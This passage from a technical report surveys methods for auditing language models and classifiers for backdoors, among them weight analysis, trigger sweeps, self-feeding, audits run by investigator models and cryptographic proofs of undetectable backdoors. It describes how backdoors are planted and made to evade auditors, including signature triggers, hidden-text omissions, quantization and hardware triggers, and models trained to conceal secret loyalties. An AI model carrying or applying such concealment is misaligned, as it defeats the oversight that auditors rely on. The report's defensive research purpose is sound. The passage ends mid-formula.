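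The largest systematic study of detecting backdoors in finished models is the TrojAI programme. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020 to develop detection methods. Research teams submitted detectors, and the programme's testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, so the teams could not tune their detectors to the test models. The final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

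They conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a set of reference models is available. Its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", where the trace of a backdoor becomes too faint to detect statistically. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it, took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

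One of the programme's weight detectors puts all of a model's weights in one list and fits a logistic regression to the most informative ones. On question-answering models, subtracting a reference model's weights raised the detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. On one collection of object-detection models, which find and label things in images, its AUC was 0.52 with the reference and 0.55 without it. Another team's detector reached 0.93 on the same collection, so those models contained detectable signs of tampering that this method missed.

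Reese and colleagues report that detectors tended to fit the particular collection they were trained on, and that changes in training settings such as the learning rate could disrupt them. Clean models sometimes learned shortcuts that looked like backdoors and caused false alarms. Weight analysis also usually returns a probability without showing the trigger, which makes it hard to prove that someone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a quick first screen, then trying to recover the trigger from the models it flags. Khilar's method is unusual in giving the auditor a word to test.

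Less reliable backdoors were also sometimes harder to find. The programme had mostly required its backdoors to work nearly every time. The four best detectors from one round on language models had AUCs of 1.0, but these fell when the testers applied the detectors to 12 models with less reliable backdoors, in the worst case to roughly chance. The sample is small, and the same kind of test caused only a slight decline in an earlier round.

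The report leaves models with more than about 7 billion weights to future research. Its conclusions about size are therefore based on a trend among smaller models, and other kinds of detectors could behave differently.

### Looking for a backdoor without a base

The methods described so far are hard to apply to an original foundation model. It has no base model whose weights could be subtracted, and nobody can train hundreds of comparable foundation models, half of them poisoned, to teach a classifier the difference. Teams in TrojAI had some success training several "student" models to imitate the suspect and looking for discrepancies between the students and the original. The students serve as a reference, but creating them requires running the suspect.

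In Microsoft's Lazarus study, Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors by changing fewer than ten neurons. They made 114 edited checkpoints from three models with 8 to 31 billion weights, and collected 103 public checkpoints for comparison. Calling the public checkpoints "clean" means only that the researchers had not edited them, since nobody had proved that they were free of other backdoors.

The first auditors were two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For each checkpoint, an auditor started a new session and had up to two hours to label the model as tampered with, clean or undetermined. It received no base model and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look. The auditors could also run the suspect model, so these results don't come from the weights alone.

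| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra was the better detector of edited checkpoints, flagging 83 of them and only one clean checkpoint. But it never declared a checkpoint clean, so a company seeking approval for a harmless model would have received no verdict 99% of the time. The lack of a verdict was still some evidence that a checkpoint was clean, because Astra flagged most of the edited ones and almost none of the clean ones.

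Claude Opus 5.5 judged 96 of the 103 clean checkpoints to be clean, but also 47 of the 114 backdoored ones. Almost a third of its "clean" verdicts in this experiment were therefore wrong. That proportion would be much lower in a collection where few models had backdoors, but Claude would still miss about four in ten of those that did.

Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the study doesn't show whether a second session would have reached the same verdict. Repeated sessions might help if the misses were partly due to chance, but would help less if the auditor always overlooked the same kind of checkpoint.

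Zeng and colleagues then turned the auditors' work into a fixed test that reads only the weights. They derived two measurements from how the AI models recognised edited checkpoints and three more from their own knowledge of how the edit works. Each measurement looks for neurons with unusual weights, and none needs a reference model. They fitted a logistic regression to 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

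With only 31 clean checkpoints, three false alarms are compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

The detector's low false-alarm rate depended on knowing how the attack worked. With only the two measurements derived from the AI audits, it caught 91.4% of the edited checkpoints but flagged 32.3% of the clean ones. With only the three based on the edit itself, it caught 80.0% and flagged 9.7%. An auditor who didn't know how this kind of edit works would have had to accept either many more false alarms or more missed edits.

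The edited checkpoints used for testing also came from the same three models as those used for fitting. The researchers say they have not yet tested the detector on other families of edits. Its success is best read as evidence that one known kind of tampering can be recognised in models of up to 31 billion weights, well above the sizes tested by Khilar, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and by TrojAI.

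Size may have mattered less here because the detectors measure different things. The number that failed on 7-billion-weight adapters summarises all of an adapter's tables, so ordinary variation between training runs can hide a small change. Microsoft's method measures individual neurons and keeps the most unusual ones, so a larger model does not necessarily dilute the signal. But a larger model also has more harmless neurons that might look unusual by chance, so this advantage may not hold as models keep growing.

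Even a rough check of this kind complements Microsoft's earlier scanner, which starts from poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. The Lazarus edit involves no such examples, but it can still be detected in the weights. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the checkpoint with a trusted base where one exists. The Lazarus edit changes a few neurons by a large amount, while fine-tuning and quantizing change weights throughout the model, so the edit should stand out in the difference.

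A backdoor that enters during pretraining leaves no clean earlier version to subtract, and the behaviour may be spread across many neurons, none of which looks unusual. Khilar, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all tested backdoors that someone had added to a finished model, so their results provide little evidence about a foundation model whose developer trained the backdoor into it from the start, knowingly or not.

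## Testing the model through its outputs

An auditor who has no trusted base can still run the model in a sandbox and test what it does. This can be done with any model, including a foundation model whose developer may have trained the backdoor into it, and most of the tests need only the ability to send queries. But the auditor will find a backdoor only if at least one input activates it and they recognise the payload.

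### Sweeping through candidate triggers

The most direct test is to add possible triggers to ordinary prompts and look for the ones that change the model's behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on roughly 800 backdoored models, which they made from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, the triggered model stops refusing harmful requests, labels harmful prompts as safe, writes in an extremely negative tone, or disparages one famous person.

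Each sweep tested about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger, by inserting each candidate into about 150 prompts. A classifier, a text match or a second language model checked each output for the payload. The sweep then ranked the candidates by attack success rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17. In three of the models that mislabel harmful prompts, it worked on 83% to 100% of those prompts, and nothing comparable appeared in the matched clean model.

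A real auditor should expect to do worse, because Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in the pool. Llama-3.1-8B, one of their six base models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would contain any particular token less than a fifth of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary solves this problem for single-token triggers but takes about five times as many tests. They also inserted the candidates at the position the attacker had used in training, and they knew which payload to look for. However, some of the misses may be due to weak backdoors. In the 7-billion-weight model, the negative tone appeared on at most 5% of triggered prompts, and no ranking can reliably pick out a trigger with so little effect.

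The number of outputs needed rises steeply with the length of the trigger. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million outputs. Those tokens form 24,000² = 576 million ordered pairs, so trying every pair on the same prompts takes about 86 billion outputs. A machine that produces 100 short outputs a second would finish the single tokens in ten hours and the pairs in 27 years.

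A single-token sweep may still expose a longer trigger phrase, since Microsoft found that one token of the trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. An auditor who has a trusted base model could also use Khilar's weight comparison to rank candidate tokens. Pairing only the 100 highest-ranked tokens with one another would take 1.5 million outputs, fewer than the single-token sweep.

Triggers that depend on meaning can be easier to activate than a fixed phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoors on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", and tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. The model had learned to respond to a wider set of names than the attacker chose, and a sweep needs to include only one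 of them.

The backdoor against a famous person has no inserted trigger. The model writes negatively about Elon Musk and normally about everyone else. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest backdoor in their collection, because an auditor who has no reason to suspect that he is the target wouldn't find it by searching through tokens. The auditor could instead ask about many people, companies and countries. A thousand names with 150 prompts each would take only 150,000 outputs, although the judge would have to allow for people about whom an accurate answer is also negative.

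### Strings that work without being the trigger

A high score in a sweep doesn't prove that the auditor has found a trigger. The input may be a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its safety training and can work on models without backdoors too. In the Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, a typical unrelated token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first place in that ranking was uninformative. In two other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

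Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but for many downloads this is a weak sign. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless, and abliterated models comply with harmful requests by design. Jailbreaks may be less of a problem when the payload is an action. A random token is unlikely to make an agent upload a password file that the task never mentioned, so a candidate trigger that does so deserves attention even if it works only occasionally.

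Jailbreaks also defeat searches that use the model's gradients instead of trying every token. Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output, so an auditor with the weights can start with a random five-token string and improve it step by step until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this search, and none recovered a planted trigger. Many strings can make a model comply, and the search stops at the first one it reaches.

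To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they propose a filter based on curvature, which needs access to the model's internal activity. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the model with weights θ registers that it should refuse input x. The filter computes

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises the strength of this connection. For a candidate c, the auditor compares σ₁ with and without c in the prompt:

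ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c) / σ₁(x without c).

When a model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger makes the model bypass the weights that carry out refusal, so σ₁ falls and ρ drops well below 1. Nearly all the planted triggers had a ρ of at most 0.80, while most of the high-scoring jailbreak strings had a ρ above 0.80. The method originally used a cut-off of 0.70, so the cut-off probably needs confirming on new models.

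In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan using this curvature score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while the gradient searches never did. An attacker who controls training might be able to disguise this signal, like any other internal activity. An auditor can reduce that risk by using the score to choose which candidates to examine first, without discarding any.

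### Feeding the model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, have the model generate the candidates for a sweep, a method they call self-feeding. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt, such as "How do I make coffee?", and then sends the model's answer back as if it were the next user's message, without the earlier conversation. The auditor repeats this for up to ten rounds, checking after each one for keywords that may indicate the payload.

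The method was tested on six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights, fine-tuned for the test to reply with the name of an attack, such as data exfiltration, when a user asks for something like login credentials. One chain on a Mistral model started with "What is Python?" and drifted into short offers of help. In the eighth round the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and in the ninth it answered its own request with the payload.

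Self-feeding exposed the backdoor from 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, or 19.2%. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one. If every prompt had the same independent 19.2% chance on every model, 20 prompts would expose a backdoored model with probability

1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 98.6%.

Self-feeding should then miss only one model in 70, but it missed one of six. The average hides large differences between the models.

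| Model | Weights | Successful prompts out of 20 | Chance of at least one success in 20 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | over 99.9% |
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 64.2% |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0% |

Extra prompts help a lot when each has some chance of success, but not if the model never drifts towards its trigger. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the last column isn't a real prediction, because they estimated each rate from the same 20 results. Gemma-3's true rate may be above zero, since 20 prompts would all fail about 36% of the time even if each had a 5% chance of success. Hasan and Hossain suggest that Gemma-3 may have memorised the backdoor less well, but they haven't tried the exact training phrases on it, so the backdoor may not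 work in that model.

Of the 25 chains that raised an alarm, 23 came from backdoored models, which gives the reported precision of 92%. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama-3.2. In one, the model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition, and in the other it invented a science-fiction story about an AI that watches a population. Counted by model, self-feeding flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Stopping after four rounds removed both false alarms and still flagged the same five, but Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking at the finished results, so it needs testing on other models.

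Their set-up probably also made detection easier. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the training data, so when the model has to write the user's message, it tends to write a trigger. Microsoft's scanner uses the same leak of memorised training text. Hasan and Hossain have not tested the 1% to 3% of poisoned data that they consider realistic, and they warn that self-feeding could work much less well at those rates. One of the 20 starting prompts, "I lost my credentials can you help", was also close to the triggers, and Mistral immediately answered it with the payload. Without that prompt, the success rate falls slightly to 20 of 114, and the method still flags the same five models.

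Self-feeding needs at most 200 queries per model and takes minutes, so it is worth trying on any downloaded model. The auditor can read any payload directly in the model's output, but learns little if none appears.

### Audits run by another model

Ordinary starting prompts may never touch on the subject of a backdoor, and writing new ones by hand is slow. Several research groups therefore use a second model as an investigator. A human auditor describes what to look for in a sentence or two. The investigator turns this into a conversation with the model being tested, reading each reply before it writes the next message. A language model acting as judge scores the transcripts, and a person reads the most worrying ones. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, works this way.

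*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and was also trained not to admit it. The investigator could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and set of tools.

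The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, another model writes many different opening texts, which the suspect model continues without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the suspect model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only its outputs.

These averages are probably too optimistic for backdoors. Flattery and some of the other behaviours appear in ordinary answers, without a trigger. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. When the model had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared after the stronger of the two kinds of training against confessions. The poisoned records that Boisvert and colleagues used to backdoor agents resemble these example conversations.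 All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator with ten guesses would report one in a clean model.

Which tool worked better also depended on the behaviour. The investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs when it read Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 when it used chat alone. But it recognised a concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 with chat alone. An auditor should therefore use more than one method, even if one has the higher average.

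Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a harder test case. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. The models did this in about 70% of such conversations, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user gave no sign of such views.

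The researchers then varied how much the auditor knew. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions, starting the model's reply with the first words of a confession, and letting the model write the user's messages. None exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that it might exist, or when it also knew what kind of user activated it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, success ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique. Petri's audits also failed to distinguish the altered models from ordinary ones until the auditor knew more.

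When the auditor knew everything, Petri elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three models. But the unmodified 1.5-billion-weight model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. An investigator that pushes hard enough towards one answer can apparently get it from a clean model. The auditor should run the same audit on a comparable model without the suspect model's training and compare the results.

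The judge makes mistakes too. Lamerton and Roger compared their judge's verdicts with human labels on 50 conversations. The two matched on 45, and the other five were false alarms by the judge. Error rates can also vary widely between judges. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) had judges decide whether an answer used a hidden piece of text. GPT-4.1 wrongly answered yes in 3% to 4% of cases, and a judge with 4 billion weights did so in 65%. Even at a 3% error rate, a person would have to read 300 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless transcripts.

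An audit of an agent should give the judge the agent's tool calls as well as its text. A judge that reads only the replies would approve the agent that Pallakonda and colleagues backdoored, because its replies never mention the upload. The auditor can place fake passwords in the sandbox and flag any tool call that contains one. A text search can do this more reliably than a language model, but it would miss a payload that encodes the password or deletes files instead of leaking data.

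### What a clean result proves

Suppose that an auditor runs n tests and never sees a payload. Let q be the probability that the payload appears on a randomly chosen test input. If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every q for which this probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

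Three hundred clean tests put the rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. An auditor would need at least about 300,000 independent actions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one instance of a behaviour as rare as the one Cohere reported in Qwen. Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% on their prompts. Those 30 answers came from only ten prompts, each sampled three times, and repeating a prompt gives weaker evidence than testing a new one.

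The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. In Khilar's example, the model repeats a user's wrong guess only after "Quartz ledger:". If an auditor ran a million ordinary questions without seeing this, the rate on ordinary questions would be below about 0.0003%, but the payload would still appear nearly every time the attacker supplied the phrase. The calculation is useful for limiting the estimated rate of accidental behavior, such as a harmless habit left over from training, provided that the tests resemble the agent's real work. It does not cover inputs that an attacker sends on purpose. For some kinds of backdoor, researchers have proved that no practical number of queries would find the trigger.

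An auditor can also miss a payload when the trigger is present. Russinovich trained models with 4 to 120 billion weights to ignore any text between two special marks. If a document states a patient's diagnosis between the marks, the model replies that the document doesn't specify it. A related model overlooks planted security flaws when it reviews code. Because the payload is an omission, the answer looks like that of an unmodified model that found nothing to report. The outputs contained no measurable trace of the hidden text, so someone monitoring them without knowing the marks would see nothing wrong.

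An auditor who knows the marks can find this backdoor by asking eight questions, each about a fact the auditor has placed between the marks. The ordinary models answered all eight correctly, and the backdoored ones answered none. An auditor who only suspects that the backdoor uses marks can try several conventions. Russinovich screened 192 candidates with a white-box method, and asking eight questions about each would take 1,536 queries. The attack also works with ordinary-looking conventions, such as comment tags in code, so the auditor should start with those that appear in the agent's own files.

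If the auditor has the base model, small differences between its ordinary answers and those of the model being checked may suggest that someone has changed the model for a particular purpose. Hughes and colleagues tested whether an attacker could remove such differences by penalising them during training. The backdoor that changes the model's tone survived in most of the smaller models, with an average success rate of about 68%. The backdoor meant to suppress refusals mostly failed, and its success rate fell from about 39% to 9%. In the 8-billion-weight model, the training damaged general ability so badly that an owner would probably notice. An attacker can therefore sometimes hide a backdoor from this comparison, but doing so may weaken the backdoor or damage the model.

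### Triggers outside the wording of a prompt

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes backdoors that activate when a conversation reaches a chosen turn, whatever the messages contain. Across four families of open models, they worked 98.10% of the time on average. A test with one question per conversation can't reach a trigger set for a later turn, but a long enough conversation on any topic would expose it.

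In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a harmless first question leads the model to use a particular word in its answer, and that word activates the backdoor in the next turn. A filter applied only to the user's messages misses the trigger. The experiments mainly covered two-turn conversations, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Because an agent's context grows with every tool call, some tests should run as long as its longest real jobs.

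In agents that accept speech, the trigger can be a particular person's voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech models to misbehave when one person talks, using as little as two minutes of real recordings of that person. In one experiment, the model inserted a money-transfer instruction into 96.9% of the target's transcripts, and agents given these transcripts carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. A test with other people's voices would miss this backdoor, so a company could run recordings of its executives through its speech model and compare the transcripts with those from an unrelated model.

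A model can also behave differently after quantization. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave when a user quantizes them in the GGUF format. The attack worked for three models and nine GGUF number formats, and quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies an attacker who can't influence the quantization or access the user's machine. The attack relies on the user testing the model at full precision and quantizing it afterwards.

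Quantizing a signed checkpoint oneself therefore does not protect against an attacker who prepared the full-precision weights to misbehave after quantization. The auditor may need two copies of the model, a full-precision one to compare with the base and a quantized one to test.

The hardware can also serve as a trigger. A chip rounds its results as it adds long lists of numbers, so the total can depend on the order of the additions, and different chips use different orders. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), the exact answer is 1, but one NVIDIA chip returns 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905. The researchers altered image classifiers so that such differences decide how the model labels a chosen picture. Across five NVIDIA set-ups, this worked in more than 94% of attempts for every pair, except for two set-ups that compute one of the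 models identically. The attacker has to prepare for each picture separately, and the attack's success fell as the number of pictures grew.

Those experiments didn't involve language models. In November 2026, *Weight2Shell*, by the security company CertiK, showed a similar effect in an agent. CertiK typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, which sent the message to a language model on a Mac, and the computer's Calculator opened. When Codex sent the same greeting to a model on an NVIDIA A100, the model replied politely and no program opened. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 digests. CertiK traced a difference between the machines to how they handled extremely small numbers. When it doubled 4,096 of these numbers, the Mac returned zero every time, while the A100 always returned the correct result. This is one company's demonstration with a harmless payload, so it shows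 that the attack is possible but not how easily others could repeat it.

Two organisations with identical files may therefore see different behaviour. One can rely on the other's output tests only if its hardware and software match too.

The table lists what can expose each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Test that can expose it | Test that is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Token sweep, if part of the phrase is enough; self-feeding, if the model repeats its training text | Ordinary requests |
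| Class of words | Sweep that includes any member of the class | Sweep without a related word |
| Named person or topic | Questions about many people and topics, with the answers compared | Sweep through random tokens |
| Writing style or language | The same prompts rewritten in several styles and languages | Prompts in one standard style |
| Date | The same tests with future dates in the context | Tests with only today's date |
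| Build-up over several turns | Conversations as long as real jobs | Single questions |
| A person's voice | Recordings of likely targets | Text, or other people's voices |
| Number format | Tests of the quantized file | Tests at full precision |
| Hardware | Tests on the chip and software the agent will use | Tests on another machine |

Some of these tests take little compute. An auditor can change any date in the text that the runtime adds, without waiting for that day to come. Testing every date in the next ten years on 150 prompts would take about 550,000 outputs, less than a sixth of the 3.6 million in a token sweep. But this tests only dates that the runtime provides. If a model infers the date from news stories or file timestamps, the auditor would need to change those as well.

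### Testing the configuration that will run

The auditor should test the exact configuration the agent will use, including the quantized file, chat template, engine, chip, standing instructions, tools and randomness settings. If the auditor supplies the model maker's template but the runtime later uses the one in the download, the tests will miss any backdoor in the downloaded template. Testing has to come after the last change to the weights, because *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* cites an attack in which a user's own fine-tuning activates dormant behaviour.

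Testing each configuration can multiply the work. A company that runs an agent on both laptops and servers has at least two configurations to test, and a new version of the engine may change the rounding again. Customers of a hosted model often can't see which chips or number format the provider uses, so they can test the current service but may not notice when it changes. Operators who run the model themselves can store a description of the tested configuration beside the approved digests and have the runtime block the agent from starting if either one differs.

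## What has been proved about backdoors that tests cannot find

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no test could find in a reasonable time, though better tests will catch some of the backdoors that today's tests miss. Each proof covers a particular kind of model, and nearly all assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve quickly. None covers an open-weight language model of the kind that an agent runtime downloads. Some other proofs favour the defender.

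Discussions of "undetectable" backdoors often mix up three claims. Sometimes a researcher has proved that no efficient test can find the backdoor. More often, the tools the researcher tried did not find it, but a better one might. A proof may also apply only to attackers with a particular kind of access, such as those who can set the weights directly, and not to those who can only add text to the training data.

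### A definition of "undetectable"

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret method of getting any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and sells the use of it to applicants. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

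Let Train be the honest training procedure, which produces a model h. The dishonest company uses another procedure, which produces a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, it can change any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. An auditor runs a test A on a model without knowing which procedure made it, and A(h) = 1 means that the test flags the model. The test's advantage is

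Adv(A) = |Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|,

which is the difference between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than any such power as the key gets longer. A test that flags 30% of the backdoored models would then also flag almost exactly 30% of the honest ones.

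A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only send queries can distinguish the backdoored model from one produced by the honest training algorithm, Train. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for tests that examine all the weights. A proof is therefore relevant to a real audit only to the extent that the models Train produces resemble the ones people use.

### Why no set of test prompts is enough

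The black-box result uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it does what the attacker wants. The attacker holds the key and can trigger this behavior at will, but a tester would have to forge a signature to trigger it.

At a typical level of security, forging a signature takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second. Part of an ordinary trigger phrase may activate a backdoor, but a signature with one wrong character is invalid. The model can't leak a working trigger, because checking signatures requires only the public key.

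Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a backdoor that tests cannot find to the output of any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. No efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Even a large set of test prompts, each chosen after seeing the previous answers, is therefore not enough.

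The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. An operator who finds a triggered request in the logs can block it, but the attacker can sign another.

The theorem concerns classifiers, but the argument doesn't depend on the kind of output. A company that hosts a language model could run a signature check beside it, and customers who see only the answers would have no practical way to discover this. An auditor who downloads and reads the weights might notice the check, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it from such an auditor. But the auditor still couldn't produce an input that passes the check and triggers the backdoor.

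The same paper also shows that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that ordinary training leaves unchanged. The owner couldn't remove a backdoor from such a network by fine-tuning it, but would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

### When the auditor has every weight

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one narrow class of networks, an attacker can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. These networks have one hidden layer and are trained with a method called random Fourier features. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and keeps them fixed, then trains only the final weights, which combine its outputs into a yes or no. The attacker follows this method faithfully on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers.

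The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same family of problems. An efficient test that detected the backdoor could also be used to solve these lattice problems, which could undermine that encryption. The paper sketches a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

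The theorem doesn't cover large language models, because they have dozens of layers and training changes nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether the hidden backdoor would survive further training. The backdoor is also replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can trigger the backdoor on any other input.

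In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoored network with two common Python libraries, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't need special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean networks. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because another test might have found a difference, and the researchers didn't try to reproduce the argument about lattices.

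The random-number result also affects proposals to verify how a model was trained. Even if a client demanded a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, the backdoored network would pass. To rule this out, the client would also have to supply the random numbers or make the trainer prove that they were honestly drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such checks only suit a client who rents computing power, because a client who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed procedure to verify.

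### Extensions to deeper networks

Later researchers have tried to prove white-box undetectability for networks closer to those in use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method, but requires the honest developer to obfuscate the finished model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are very hard to understand. The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

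Under this assumption, and if one-way functions exist, the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The paper extends the idea to language models by also assuming that the attacker can hide information in ordinary-looking text. But developers publish language models as plain tables of weights, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for a model of any useful size. If it became practical, an operator could still refuse to run obfuscated models, since the theorem covers only the difficulty of telling a backdoored model from other obfuscated models.

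Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied already-trained image classifiers, including modern designs with many layers. A trained classifier has one fixed set of weights, so there is no random process to compare it with. The researchers therefore add random noise to the original weights and treat the noisy copy as the clean model. The noise doesn't change the classifier's answer if it prefers its chosen label by a wide enough margin. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from the noisy copy is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a slight excess of variation along a hidden direction that involves only a few of the variables.

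An auditor who has the original file can still compare digests and see that somebody changed the weights. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the auditor couldn't tell whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise, but could reject the download and use the original. The backdoor would be most dangerous in a classifier that the attacker trained and published, because nobody else would have a clean copy.

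In the experiments, the backdoored classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which raises a question about the proof. If the noisy copies behave exactly like the originals, as the proof requires, an auditor could use accuracy to tell the backdoored classifiers from the noisy copies. Either the noise made the classifiers less accurate, or the guarantee is loose for networks of this size, because it describes what happens as networks grow. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which is what a test would have if it flagged 22% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. The claim about every efficient test rests on the proof alone, since this figure covers only those three detectors. The proof and the experiments both concern image classifiers, so neither establishes anything about language models.

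The strongest guarantee comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The earlier white-box backdoors are hidden only from auditors with limited computing power, whereas this one is hidden from all auditors. Suppose that the network's first layer reduces n input numbers to m. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any test could have, is then about

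ε ≈ √(m/n),

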